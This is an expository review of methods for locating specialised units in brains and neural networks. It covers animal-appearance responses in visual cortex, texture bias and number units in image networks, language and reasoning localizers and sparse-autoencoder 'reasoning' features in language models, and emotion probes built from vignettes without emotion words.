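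In the ventral temporal cortex of the 16 people analysed, appearance explained the responses better than animacy did. This held even when participants judged whether each picture showed a living animal, a task in which the correct answer for the cow mug was "no". The front part of the area distinguished lookalikes from real animals, but less clearly than it distinguished lookalikes from ordinary objects. In the back part, the difference between lookalikes and animals was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

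The preference for snakes over ropes remained after outline was controlled for. Given this result, however, it may be a response to whatever makes a snake look like an animal, so "animal-like appearance" is a safer description of the region's preference than "animate". The timing of responses also fits this reading. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) recorded electrical activity at the scalp and found that the earliest responses to lookalikes were very similar to the responses to animals. Responses reflecting that the lookalikes were really objects came later and were weaker.

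The ventral temporal cortex responds more strongly to some animals than to others, rather than dividing animals sharply from everything else. According to *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex*, this apparent scale of animacy reflects how closely each animal resembles human faces and bodies, and the animal's place in the biological hierarchy is not a separate factor. Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, found that two factors contributed separately and together fully explained the scale. One was how easily an animal's visual features identify it as an animal, and the other was agency, the degree to which people perceive it as a social agent. The evidence for a property beyond appearance is therefore stronger for agency than for biological category.

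### Image-recognition networks and the same pictures

Bracci and colleagues also ran pictures of the cow mugs through two image-recognition networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, and asked people to arrange the pictures by similarity. The table shows how well each of the two ways of grouping matched the networks' last-layer responses and people's arrangements.

| | Correlation with animacy | Correlation with appearance |
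|---|---|---|
| People's similarity judgements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

Both networks grouped the cow mug with the mug, unlike the ventral temporal cortex. They date from 2014 and 2015 and had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, about 40% of them animals. The last layer computes the scores for those classes, so it is not surprising that it separated animals from artefacts. In slightly earlier layers, the correlation with appearance rose to about 0.2 but never exceeded the correlation with animacy.

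Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, later tested whether a different kind of training would bring networks closer to the brain. Networks developed the bias towards animal appearance only when trained explicitly on animal-shaped objects. Recurrent connections, in which later stages feed back to earlier ones, did not produce the bias, nor did language-informed training or a preference for shape over texture.

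The interest in shape and texture goes back to a 2019 study by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline comes with a cat's fur, so accuracy cannot show which one a network uses. The researchers made conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two animals, they chose the one that matched the shape 96% of the time. The widely used network ResNet-50 did so only 22% of the time. After the team retrained it on photographs repainted in the styles of many paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, it chose shape 81% of the time.

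A conflict image shows which of two competing cues has more influence on the response, and this depends on how strong the researcher has made each one. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues raised this kind of objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much performance fell. In this test, the networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the form of small parts, and newer designs and training methods reduced that reliance. The 2019 result still shows that these older networks and people respond differently to conflicting cues, but it is weaker evidence that the networks ignore shape.

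Some recent work on neural networks has adopted the image controls of vision science. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (2025) studied how networks respond to illusory faces, such as a pattern in an object that looks like two eyes and a mouth. It compared the networks' responses to 96 pictures, then repeated the comparison after adjusting the pictures' brightness and spatial frequency with SHINE_color, an extension of SHINE for colour images. This adjustment controls for low-level properties of the pictures but leaves in place the eye-like features that produce the illusion.

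### Units that respond to number

Researchers have also reported units in image-recognition networks that respond to the number of objects in a picture, but confounds are especially hard to remove when testing this claim. If all dots are the same size, 16 dots cover four times as much area as four dots. A researcher can shrink the 16 dots until the total areas match, but each dot is then smaller, and the total length of the outlines is still twice as great. This is because, at a fixed total area, outline length grows with the square root of the number of dots. A unit that adds up edges would therefore still distinguish 16 dots from four.

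In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition* (2019), Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder used three sets of dot pictures to separate responses to number from responses to other visual features. The first set varied the dots' size and spacing, the second kept total area and density the same across numbers, and the third used different shapes while equalising the overall extent of the group. The researchers called a unit number-selective if its response depended on number but showed no significant effect of set and no significant interaction between number and set. About 10% of the units in the network's final feature layer were number-selective, although the network had been trained only to classify photographs.

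Zhang and Wu disputed the finding in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They argued that the sample of pictures was too small for a network with so many units, and that the same analysis could find "number" units in a network with random, untrained connections. A small sample also weakens the requirement that the picture set have no significant effect, as it does for matched word lists. Larger samples would help with both problems. Testing the selected units on new pictures, as with the language localizer, would help exclude units selected by chance.

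## Contrasting two sets of text: selective units and "reasoning" features in language models

Researchers often look for the parts of a language model that handle grammar, arithmetic or reasoning by running two sets of text through the model and finding the units whose activations differ most between them. Some use the same sentences and nonwords that neuroscientists show to people in scanners. As in brain studies, the two sets usually differ in several properties, and a model has so many units that the activations of some will always differ by chance.

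### The language localizer in language models

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) took the localizer that Fedorenko and colleagues had developed for the brain and applied it to 18 language models. The researchers gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords. For each unit in each layer's output, they used a t-test to compare the activations for the two sets. They called the units with the highest t-values the model's language network. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in all, so the top 1% is about 1,310 units.

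To test whether a model depends on these units, the researchers ablated them, removing their contribution while the model ran. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so with a random 1% of its units ablated, but with its language units ablated it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Across ten models, ablating only 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The effect size, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation), was 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random ones.

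AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the selected units on new stimuli in the four conditions of the human experiment, from ordinary sentences to scrambled nonwords. The pattern of responses resembled the one in human language areas. The units responded less to arithmetic, C++ code and random characters. The researchers had not used any of the new sentences or nonwords to select the units, so chance is unlikely to explain these results.

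Predictability could still be a confound. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, and sentences are much more predictable than nonsense. A unit that responded to predictability would respond more strongly to sentences than to nonsense, and its responses to scrambled words and to nonsense with normal grammar would probably fall in between. The weak response to C++ code counts against this explanation, because code is fairly predictable too. Tokenization is another nuisance property. The two sets have equal numbers of words, but models usually split unfamiliar strings into more tokens. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token, which is often a whole word in a sentence and a fragment in a nonword string.

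Ablation does not show which property the units respond to. In people, damage confined to the language areas leaves arithmetic and general reasoning largely intact. A language model, however, receives every task as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot perform any of them. The collapse therefore shows that the model needs these units to process text, but not that they are specialised for language. Random units are also a weak comparison. A stricter one would use units that are as active as the language units but have no preference for sentences.

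### Localizers for arithmetic and for other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted localizers for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network becomes more active as a task gets harder, so its localizer contrasts hard and easy arithmetic. The theory of mind network is active when people reason about what others think. Its localizer contrasts stories in which a character holds a false belief with stories in which a photograph or map is out of date. Both involve an incorrect representation of the world, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind.

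Ablating the selected units had the expected effect in three of ten models for reasoning and in four of ten for social inference.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 11 language models and five models that also accept images. The researchers ablated the 1% of units with the highest t-values, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%, and measured accuracy on three social and three mathematical benchmarks. Removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the other ablations on any benchmark. On one mathematical benchmark, removing the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the top ones. Removing units selected by the arithmetic localizer also lowered accuracy on all three social benchmarks more than removing units selected by the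 social localizer.

The stimuli may explain part of this failure. The hard problems used numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones used numbers from 1 to 20. Both sets used only addition and subtraction. Because only the hard set contains three-digit numbers, a unit that detects them would rank highly without doing any arithmetic. The social stimuli have a similar problem, because the belief stories contain people and the photograph stories do not. A unit that responds to names or pronouns could be mistaken for one that responds to beliefs.

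The logic of the arithmetic localizer may not apply to language models either. Harder problems produce more activity in the brain's multiple demand network. A language model performs the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the problem is, so there is no obvious reason for its arithmetic units to be more active for larger numbers.

The bottom units were not a neutral control, because the lowest t-values belong to units that respond more to the easy problems than to the hard ones. Jamaa and colleagues describe these units as the least involved in the task, but they may well take part in arithmetic, so damage from removing them is less surprising than it first appears. The comparison with random units avoids this problem, and it still gave no evidence that the top units were special.

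The social localizer is more vulnerable to chance because it has only ten stories in each set. In a model the size of LLaMA-3-8B, taking the top 1% of units would select about 1,310 even if none responded to beliefs, and each would look significant on its own at the 1% level. Ten stories per set are enough to locate the network in a human brain, but researchers there can also use its known anatomical location and the similar responses of neighbouring voxels.

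### Selecting units by their effect on the answer

A later study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), found much clearer specialisation by changing both the stimuli and the selection rule. It used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, one arithmetic pair changes 86 + 15 to 86 + 16, and a social pair changes an event so that the expected emotion is gratitude instead of anger.

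For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the difference in activation between the two versions by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that neuron would shift the model from one answer to the other. The product approximates the effect of patching in the neuron's activation from the other version. A neuron that responds equally to both versions scores zero, which excludes neurons that merely detect numbers or people. The researchers kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons for each task.

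In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, two tasks shared on average 12.9% of their selected neurons if they came from the same domain and 3.0% if they came from different domains. Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's neurons and measured the effect on other tasks.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
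|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Minimal pairs control for topic within a task but not between tasks. Social problems all mention people and feelings, while physical problems mention objects and materials, so tasks in one domain could use the same neurons just because they share vocabulary. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an early model that represents the meanings of such words but cannot solve the reasoning problems. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This comparison alone would not be decisive, because GPT-2 is also much smaller than the other models. The stronger evidence is that the overlap between neurons still carried information about the domains after directly controlling for how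 similar the prompts were in meaning.

A unit can respond strongly to hard arithmetic without affecting the answer, and one that responds only modestly can be essential. The mixed localizer results are therefore weak evidence that models lack specialised units for reasoning. Scale is unlikely to fully explain the mixed results, because the two studies tested models of overlapping sizes.

### Language neurons and number neurons

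In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) showed how much the selection rule matters. They used 44 translated sentence pairs to look for neurons specialised for Chinese or English in 17 models. In one analysis, they ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, ablated the highest-ranked ones and measured how much worse each model became at predicting new sentences. Ablating Chinese neurons damaged Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating English neurons damaged English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

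This difference between the languages depends on how the neurons are ranked. When Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how much more active they were for one language, the Chinese and English effects were each significant in seven of the nine models they retested. They describe the asymmetry as reversing, but because the counts are equal, it is safer to say that it disappeared. Some language-specific structure still seems to exist, because under the gradient ranking, the interaction between the language of the removed neurons and the language of the test was positive in every model.

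The choice of selection rule also affects claims about number neurons. Biological number neurons typically have bell-shaped tuning: they respond most strongly to a preferred number and more weakly to numbers on either side. Other neurons are monotonic, meaning their response keeps rising or falling as the number grows. Wu and colleagues recorded neurons while each model read "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40. When they selected neurons by correlation with n, they found only monotonic ones.

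This rule selects neurons by their correlation with n, so it was likely to miss bell-shaped ones. A neuron whose response peaks at the middle of the range and falls off equally on both sides has zero correlation with n, however reliable its tuning. Wu and colleagues therefore selected the 30 neurons in each model for which a quadratic curve best predicted responses to held-out numbers. They classified a neuron as bell-shaped if the curve explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line and peaked well inside the range. By this criterion, up to 43% of a model's 30 neurons were bell-shaped. Such neurons were common in most of the Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare among the top 30 in the Qwen models.

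A neuron that prefers 17 may respond to the number or only to the digits. To separate these possibilities, Wu and colleagues also presented the numbers as words, such as "seventeen", and correlated each neuron's tuning curves for digits and words. For neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves, the average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models. Random neurons in those models reached 0.30 to 0.51, so only part of the agreement is specific to the selected neurons. In most Qwen models, the correlation for bell-shaped neurons was below 0.55.

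Changing the format rules out the digits as an explanation, but not other properties of the number. Small numbers are more common than large ones in ordinary text, whether written as digits or words, so a monotonic neuron that tracked familiarity could behave consistently in both formats. Familiarity is a less natural explanation for a neuron whose response peaks in the middle of the range. Wu and colleagues suggest using stimuli without number symbols, like the dot pictures used with image networks.

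They also measured how much a result can be inflated by selecting neurons and testing them on the same data. For neurons that seemed to respond to a single concept, such as a particular city, they computed d′, the difference in standard deviations between the average response to the concept and the average response to other texts. In a representative model, d′ fell from about 6 on the data used for selection to about 2 on new data. For several concepts, it fell below the level of the pseudo-concepts that served as a chance baseline.

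### How researchers select "reasoning" features

Researchers often treat SAE features as candidates for higher-level concepts because they tend to be easier to interpret than individual neurons. Several teams have used them to study chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein extracted features from two small models as they solved school mathematics problems with and without these steps. Copying a few features from the runs with steps into the runs without them raised the log-probability of the answer.

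Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, selected features by vocabulary. They compared solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems, and noticed that the model much more often used words people use when thinking aloud, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". They chose ten words as markers of reasoning, then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output.

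Galichin and colleagues' measure, ReasonScore, uses a window around each of the ten words, from two tokens before it to three after. A feature's score is its share of the total feature activity inside these windows minus its share elsewhere, reduced if the feature responds to only a few of the words. The researchers examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and judged that 46 corresponded to uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

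The selection rule leaves a confound, because a feature that detects "perhaps" and similar words would score high by design. The window and the reduction exclude features tied to a single word, but not features that respond to a hesitant style. Looking at the texts that most activate a feature does not solve this, because hesitant words and real hesitation occur together in those texts.

### Inserting the words without the reasoning

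Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to separate the effects of wording from those of reasoning. They first took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens each from reasoning texts and another 1,000 from ordinary web text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage, computed Cohen's d between the two sources, and kept the 100 features with the largest values. They did this in 22 configurations, which varied the model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking measure.

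The average Cohen's d of the selected features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across the 14 main configurations. These are medium to large effects by the usual convention, but the features are far from perfect detectors. In one configuration that ranked features by AUROC, the top 100 had an average AUROC of only 0.667, where 0.5 is chance.

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues next found the tokens that activated it most. They inserted a few of these into web passages and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens, including adding three at the beginning, scattering them through the text and inserting short phrases. The largest effect determined the label:

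| Label | Cohen's d after insertion |
|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant |

Taking the best of eight attempts makes a positive result more likely, but with 500 passages in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2.

In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates received one of the three token-driven labels, including those with weak effects. The strictest threshold was met by 23% to 66% of candidates, but by no more than 8% in two older models, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B. Sensitivity to a few inserted words is therefore common but varies considerably between models.

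Insertion did not always reproduce the full response to reasoning text. In one configuration of Gemma-3-12B, the mean activation rose from 416.5 to 549.8 after insertion, close to the 558.3 for reasoning passages. The median rose from 26.2 to only 68.5, compared with 144.2 for reasoning passages. A few very large activations dominate these means, so the medians better reflect the typical case.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

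Ma and colleagues then used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration. Gemini received examples of text that activated a feature and hypothesized what pattern the feature detected. It then wrote texts without reasoning that contained the pattern, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that avoided it. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it produced less than 5% of that activation. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five texts of each kind per round, and stopped early if it found three false positives and three false negatives.

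None of the 248 features in the main configurations passed. One feature responded to advice on packing china, which said to wrap the plates "separately" and cushion the cups "individually". Another responded to a first-person description of stocking an office break room, which used words such as "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". This second feature did not respond to a simple subtraction problem when a paraphrase left out the narrator's planning. Both features are clearly better described as responding to a style of writing than to reasoning.

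Other examples are less convincing. In one text that supposedly contains no reasoning, the writer describes how to review a novel, saying that they need a structured approach, must first consider one aspect and will then identify another. Many people would call this planning, and planning is part of reasoning. The paraphrase of the subtraction problem keeps the method and the facts but drops the moment when the narrator works out which operation to use. A feature that detects working something out could reasonably be inactive on this paraphrase. The verdict therefore depends on how Gemini distinguishes reasoning from other text, and Gemini also gave the final classification.

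Running the same procedure on a feature that researchers already know to represent an abstract property would be a useful check. If Gemini could defeat that feature too, the test would be too severe to distinguish good features from bad ones. The experiment does not rule this out, because no feature passed in any configuration.

### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAE features to pick up cue words. They suppose that a reasoning text produces an activation with two parts. The part from the cue, such as the word "wait", has size a and always points in the same direction. The part from the reasoning has overall size b and is spread at random over k − 1 other directions, differently for each text.

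SAE training commonly penalises feature activity, with a strength λ. In this simplified setting, the best encoding shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is a single large component and survives. The reasoning consists of many small components, most of which disappear as k grows. The theorem limits how much of the reasoning part, measured by its squared size, survives on average:

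surviving part ≤ b² · 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u. Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4 and the reasoning spreads over 100 directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The typical reasoning component is only 0.1, half the cut-off, so u is 2 and at most 5.4% of the reasoning part survives. With 400 directions, less than 0.01% survives.

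The theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, so it cannot settle the dispute over whether such directions exist. If models represent a common step such as backtracking in roughly the same way each time, that step would also be a single large component and would survive like the cue. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how real SAEs learn.

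### A feature can respond to both words and reasoning

Inserting words into web text shows that the words are sufficient to raise a feature's activation, but not that the feature responds only to those words. The following invented activations illustrate the difference.

| | Without cue words | With cue words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0 | 6 |
| Reasoning text | 3 | 9 |

The insertion test compares only the two cells for ordinary text, where the effect is large, so Ma and colleagues would classify this feature as token-driven. Yet reasoning adds 3 whether or not the cue words are present. Their procedure would miss this contribution because only context-dependent features went on to the paraphrase test. Filling all four cells for every candidate would measure both effects. Ma and colleagues say that their results do not rule out features that mix cues with aspects of reasoning, or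 reasoning that is spread over many features.

Inserted words can also carry meaning. "Wait" often signals that a writer is about to reconsider, so a feature for reconsidering might respond to that meaning. The insertion results give this defence limited support. In one configuration, adding tokens to the beginning of a passage was the most effective method for about 70% of features, although tokens there have no connection with the text that follows.

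The definition of a genuine reasoning feature is also strict: it must respond reliably to reasoning, not respond to other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and remain stable when a paraphrase changes the style. Few findings in neuroscience would meet an equivalent standard. When the animal-preferring part of the visual cortex was found to respond to cow-shaped mugs, neuroscientists had to describe its preference more carefully, but they did not conclude that it has nothing to do with animals. "Reasoning-style wording" is a similarly cautious label for many of the features in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

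### The case for reasoning features

Galichin and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the criticism. Ma and colleagues used the SAE from Galichin and colleagues' study in two configurations, but selected candidate features by Cohen's d rather than by ReasonScore. Their experiment therefore challenges the general method of contrasting reasoning text with other text, but does not directly test the 46 features.

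Galichin and colleagues found the features only in models with reasoning training, not in the base models, which is some evidence that the features are not simple word detectors. A base model also processes words such as "perhaps", so it should have detectors for them too. However, reasoning training also teaches a model a distinctive style, and a feature for that style would also appear only after the training.

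Steering experiments have produced conflicting results. In Galichin and colleagues' study, amplifying the most successful of seven features raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 mathematics problems, from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more correct answers. Ma and colleagues amplified three features in a different model and found no improvement. One of these features reduced accuracy on GPQA, a four-choice science test, from 37.9% to 13.6%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's answers in general and is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

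Other researchers still accept the original interpretation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, cites ReasonScore as "direct evidence" that sparse features can reveal how models reason internally.

Better evidence for a representation of reasoning comes from *Beyond Token Scale*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, so that a feature would have to describe the passage as a whole. One of their examples was backtracking. The word "wait" is an imperfect cue for it, since a traveller can find the route blocked and decide to try another without using the word, and a request to wait by the entrance involves no backtracking. After they removed the cue words, one of these SAEs still detected 66% of the backtracking examples, while two SAEs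 that encode each token separately detected less than 5%.

Detection rates have to be read together with false alarms, and removing a list of cue words may leave others, such as "another" or "return". Even so, the large difference between SAEs trained on the same model suggests that the model's activations carry information about backtracking beyond the obvious words. If so, some of the failures that Ma and colleagues found may come from encoding one token at a time, rather than from the model lacking any representation of reasoning.

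## Matched texts: emotion without emotion words and grammar without real words

The cue-word problem also affects research on emotion, where the cue is often the name of the emotion. If a probe distinguishes "I am furious" from a neutral sentence, it may be detecting anger or only the word "furious", and the score would be the same either way. Commonly used collections of emotional text, such as the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, contain many emotion words. Researchers can separate the two explanations by writing texts that convey an emotion without naming it. Grammar researchers had already tried something similar, using sentences that are grammatical but meaningless.

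### Vignettes without emotion words

For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short vignettes that convey emotions only through events and behaviour. One describes a kitchen table with two places, an untouched plate, a man's photograph and a small urn, without mentioning grief. The set covers eight emotions, with three topics per emotion and four vignettes per topic. The topics for grief are a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. Keeman added 96 neutral texts on the same topics, and took from an existing collection, crowd-enVENT, 80 texts that contain emotion words.

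Keeman trained linear probes on the activations of six models. The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, without emotion words | Which of eight emotions, with emotion words | Which of eight emotions, without emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
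| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

The probes detected emotion perfectly in texts without emotion words. They were 1% to 7% worse at identifying which emotion it was than in texts with emotion words, and the drop was smallest for the larger models. Keeman concludes that the models have separate mechanisms for detecting emotion and for identifying which one it is, and that only the second relies partly on keywords.

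These results rule out the simplest explanation, that the probes respond only to emotion words. The evidence for two mechanisms is weaker. A single mechanism could produce both scores, since choosing between two categories is easier than choosing among eight. A score of 1.000 is also the maximum, so a small drop in performance from removing the emotion words would not show.

The drop of 1% to 7% may have other causes too. Crowdworkers wrote the texts with emotion words and a psychologist wrote the vignettes, so the two sets differ in style as well as vocabulary. In four of the six models, the activations grouped more by which set a text came from than by its emotion. The crowdworkers' texts also aren't controlled for topic. If most of their grief texts are about deaths, a probe can identify grief from the topic alone. A cleaner comparison would use each vignette twice, once unchanged and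 once with an added sentence that names the emotion.

Spreading each emotion over three topics helps only if the analysis takes topic into account. Keeman describes ordinary cross-validation, which does not hold out whole topics, so a probe tested on one vignette about bereavement will usually have been trained on others. Training on two topics and testing on the third would be stricter. Keeman also tested whether vignettes about the same emotion produced similar activations across topics, but none of the 48 tests was significant after correction. With only 12 vignettes per emotion, this is weak evidence for or against such similarity.

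Emotional stories also tend to be more vivid than neutral ones. To test whether vividness explained the result, Keeman applied the trained probe to 24 detailed but unemotional narratives with similar word counts and sentence structure. The probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes, so vividness is unlikely to be the explanation.

### What the patching result shows

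Keeman also copied activations from texts with emotion words into the model's run on a vignette. The patch succeeded in at most seven of eight pairs when the two texts had the same emotion, and in all 17 pairs when they had different emotions, such as rage and grief. Keeman interprets this as evidence that the patch carries a general signal that the text is emotional, which helps the model identify the vignette's own emotion.

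This interpretation is doubtful because Keeman defines success as a shift in the model's answer towards the emotion of the source text. Patching rage into a grief vignette therefore succeeds when the model becomes more likely to answer "rage", so the patch must have carried information about the particular emotion. Elsewhere, Keeman describes the patches as improving accuracy on the vignette, which is a different measure and would fit the interpretation.

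The difference between the two conditions is also too small to interpret. If the one failure in 25 pairs was equally likely to occur in any pair, the chance of it falling among the eight same-emotion pairs is 8/25, or 32%. None of the four patching conditions used a neutral source text, which would be the most direct test of whether the benefit comes from a general emotional signal.

### A larger set of matched pairs

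In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) expanded the vignettes into a set of 480 texts for other researchers to use. The set has 192 emotional vignettes, four for each combination of eight emotions and six types of situation. Each of these has a neutral partner. Another 48 vignettes convey milder emotions, and the remaining 48 texts are vivid but neutral.

In one of the rage vignettes, a father looks at his daughter's college fund and discovers that his brother has emptied it in six withdrawals. In the matched neutral vignette, the brother co-signed the account, six automatic deposits have gone in, and the balance has grown. The two texts share the same characters and many of the same objects, and are 82 and 81 words long. Neither contains "rage", "furious" or a similar word.

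The pairs rule out emotion words as an explanation and make length and characters unlikely explanations, but the texts in each pair still differ in vocabulary. The rage text has "zero" and "withdrawal" where the neutral one has "grown" and "deposits". Keeman tested for such differences with VADER, a program that rates a text's sentiment using a fixed word list and a few rules. It scored the emotional texts significantly more negative than the matching neutral ones (p < 10⁻⁹).

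Dividing the reported test statistic by the number of possible pairings, 192 × 192, converts this difference into an AUROC of 0.69 for VADER. The same calculation gives 0.73 for the neural emotion classifier that Keeman used to show that the texts convey emotion. VADER's fixed word list therefore separated the two groups almost as well as the neural network did.

Keeman responds that none of the strongly positive or negative words VADER found in these texts names an emotion. The most common include "hand", "block" and "clean", and "death" and "died" also appear. Vignettes about amazement scored more negatively than those about rage. This is a good defence of the claim that the texts contain no emotion words. But it does not support Keeman's broader conclusion that the emotion lies in the situation rather than the vocabulary, because "death" describes a situation and is also a word that a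 probe can detect.

A fixed word list is a weak test of whether vocabulary alone can identify the emotional texts. A stronger test would train a classifier on the pairs using only word counts. It could learn that "withdrawal" is more common in the emotional texts, even though no list of emotion words would include it. Neither of Keeman's papers reports this test in its main text. A probe's perfect score would add little if word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.95, but it would be much more impressive if they reached only 0.70.

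A story about theft has to contain words about theft, so a high score from word counts would show only that these texts cannot separate the two explanations, not that language models merely count words. Keeman's probes reached their ceiling in early layers, such as the third of 32 in one model. Keeman takes this as a sign of rapid emotional detection, but information about individual words is also available early, so this result does not separate the two explanations either.

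The vivid neutral texts describe subjects such as a lathe cutting brass or a ship navigating coastal waters. VADER separates them from the ordinary neutral texts with an AUROC of 0.68, nearly as well as it separates the emotional texts. This makes them a useful check, because a probe that had learned to detect the words VADER responds to would often mistake them for emotional texts. Keeman's earlier probe made no such mistakes on its 24 vivid texts.

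However, these texts also leave out personal relationships and anything else that matters to people. The ordinary neutral texts contain people, but nothing much happens to them. A probe that detects important events in people's lives, rather than emotion, would therefore pass both controls. Keeman acknowledges a version of this problem for positive emotions, where the emotional text may be more interesting than its matched text. One psychologist wrote all the vignettes, and no independent panel of readers has confirmed which emotions they convey.

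### Emotion directions in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards. They then calculated a direction for each emotion by taking the mean activation over its stories and subtracting the mean over all emotions.

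Properties unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced these directions. To reduce this influence, the researchers recorded activations on neutral dialogues, found the main patterns of variation, and removed those patterns from every direction. Their results were similar without this step.

*AIPsy-Affect* mistakenly lists these stories among materials that name the target emotion. Claude was instructed never to use the emotion's name or any direct synonym, and to convey it through actions, body language, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated a new set of stories with the same prompt and checked 300 of them. None used the name of its emotion or an obvious variant, and 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion.

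The stories cover the same 100 topics for every emotion, a crossed design, so topic cancels in the subtraction, as colour did in the balanced set of apples. Stock gestures that go with a particular emotion don't cancel. Sofroniew and colleagues published five randomly chosen stories for each of 12 emotions. In two of the five for "surprised", someone's jaw goes slack, and in two of the five for "nervous", someone wipes their palms on their jeans. Banning emotion words may therefore have replaced one set of surface cues with another.

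Hollowell's results suggest that such cues matter. In the replication, Hollowell used Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training, and searched ordinary documents for the passages that activated each direction most strongly. The 320 top passages for 16 fear-related directions contained only 72 distinct peaks, and Hollowell describes these directions as behaving like a single detector of racing hearts.

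The replication also measured how much of the directions' structure comes from vocabulary alone. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers that doesn't depend on context. Hollowell averaged the embeddings of the words in each story and built emotion directions from these averages. The first column below shows how well these directions' two main axes matched human ratings of emotions, and the second shows the same for directions built from activations two-thirds of the way through the network.

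| Human rating | Correlation using embeddings only | Correlation using layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal (intensity) | 0.18 | 0.67 |

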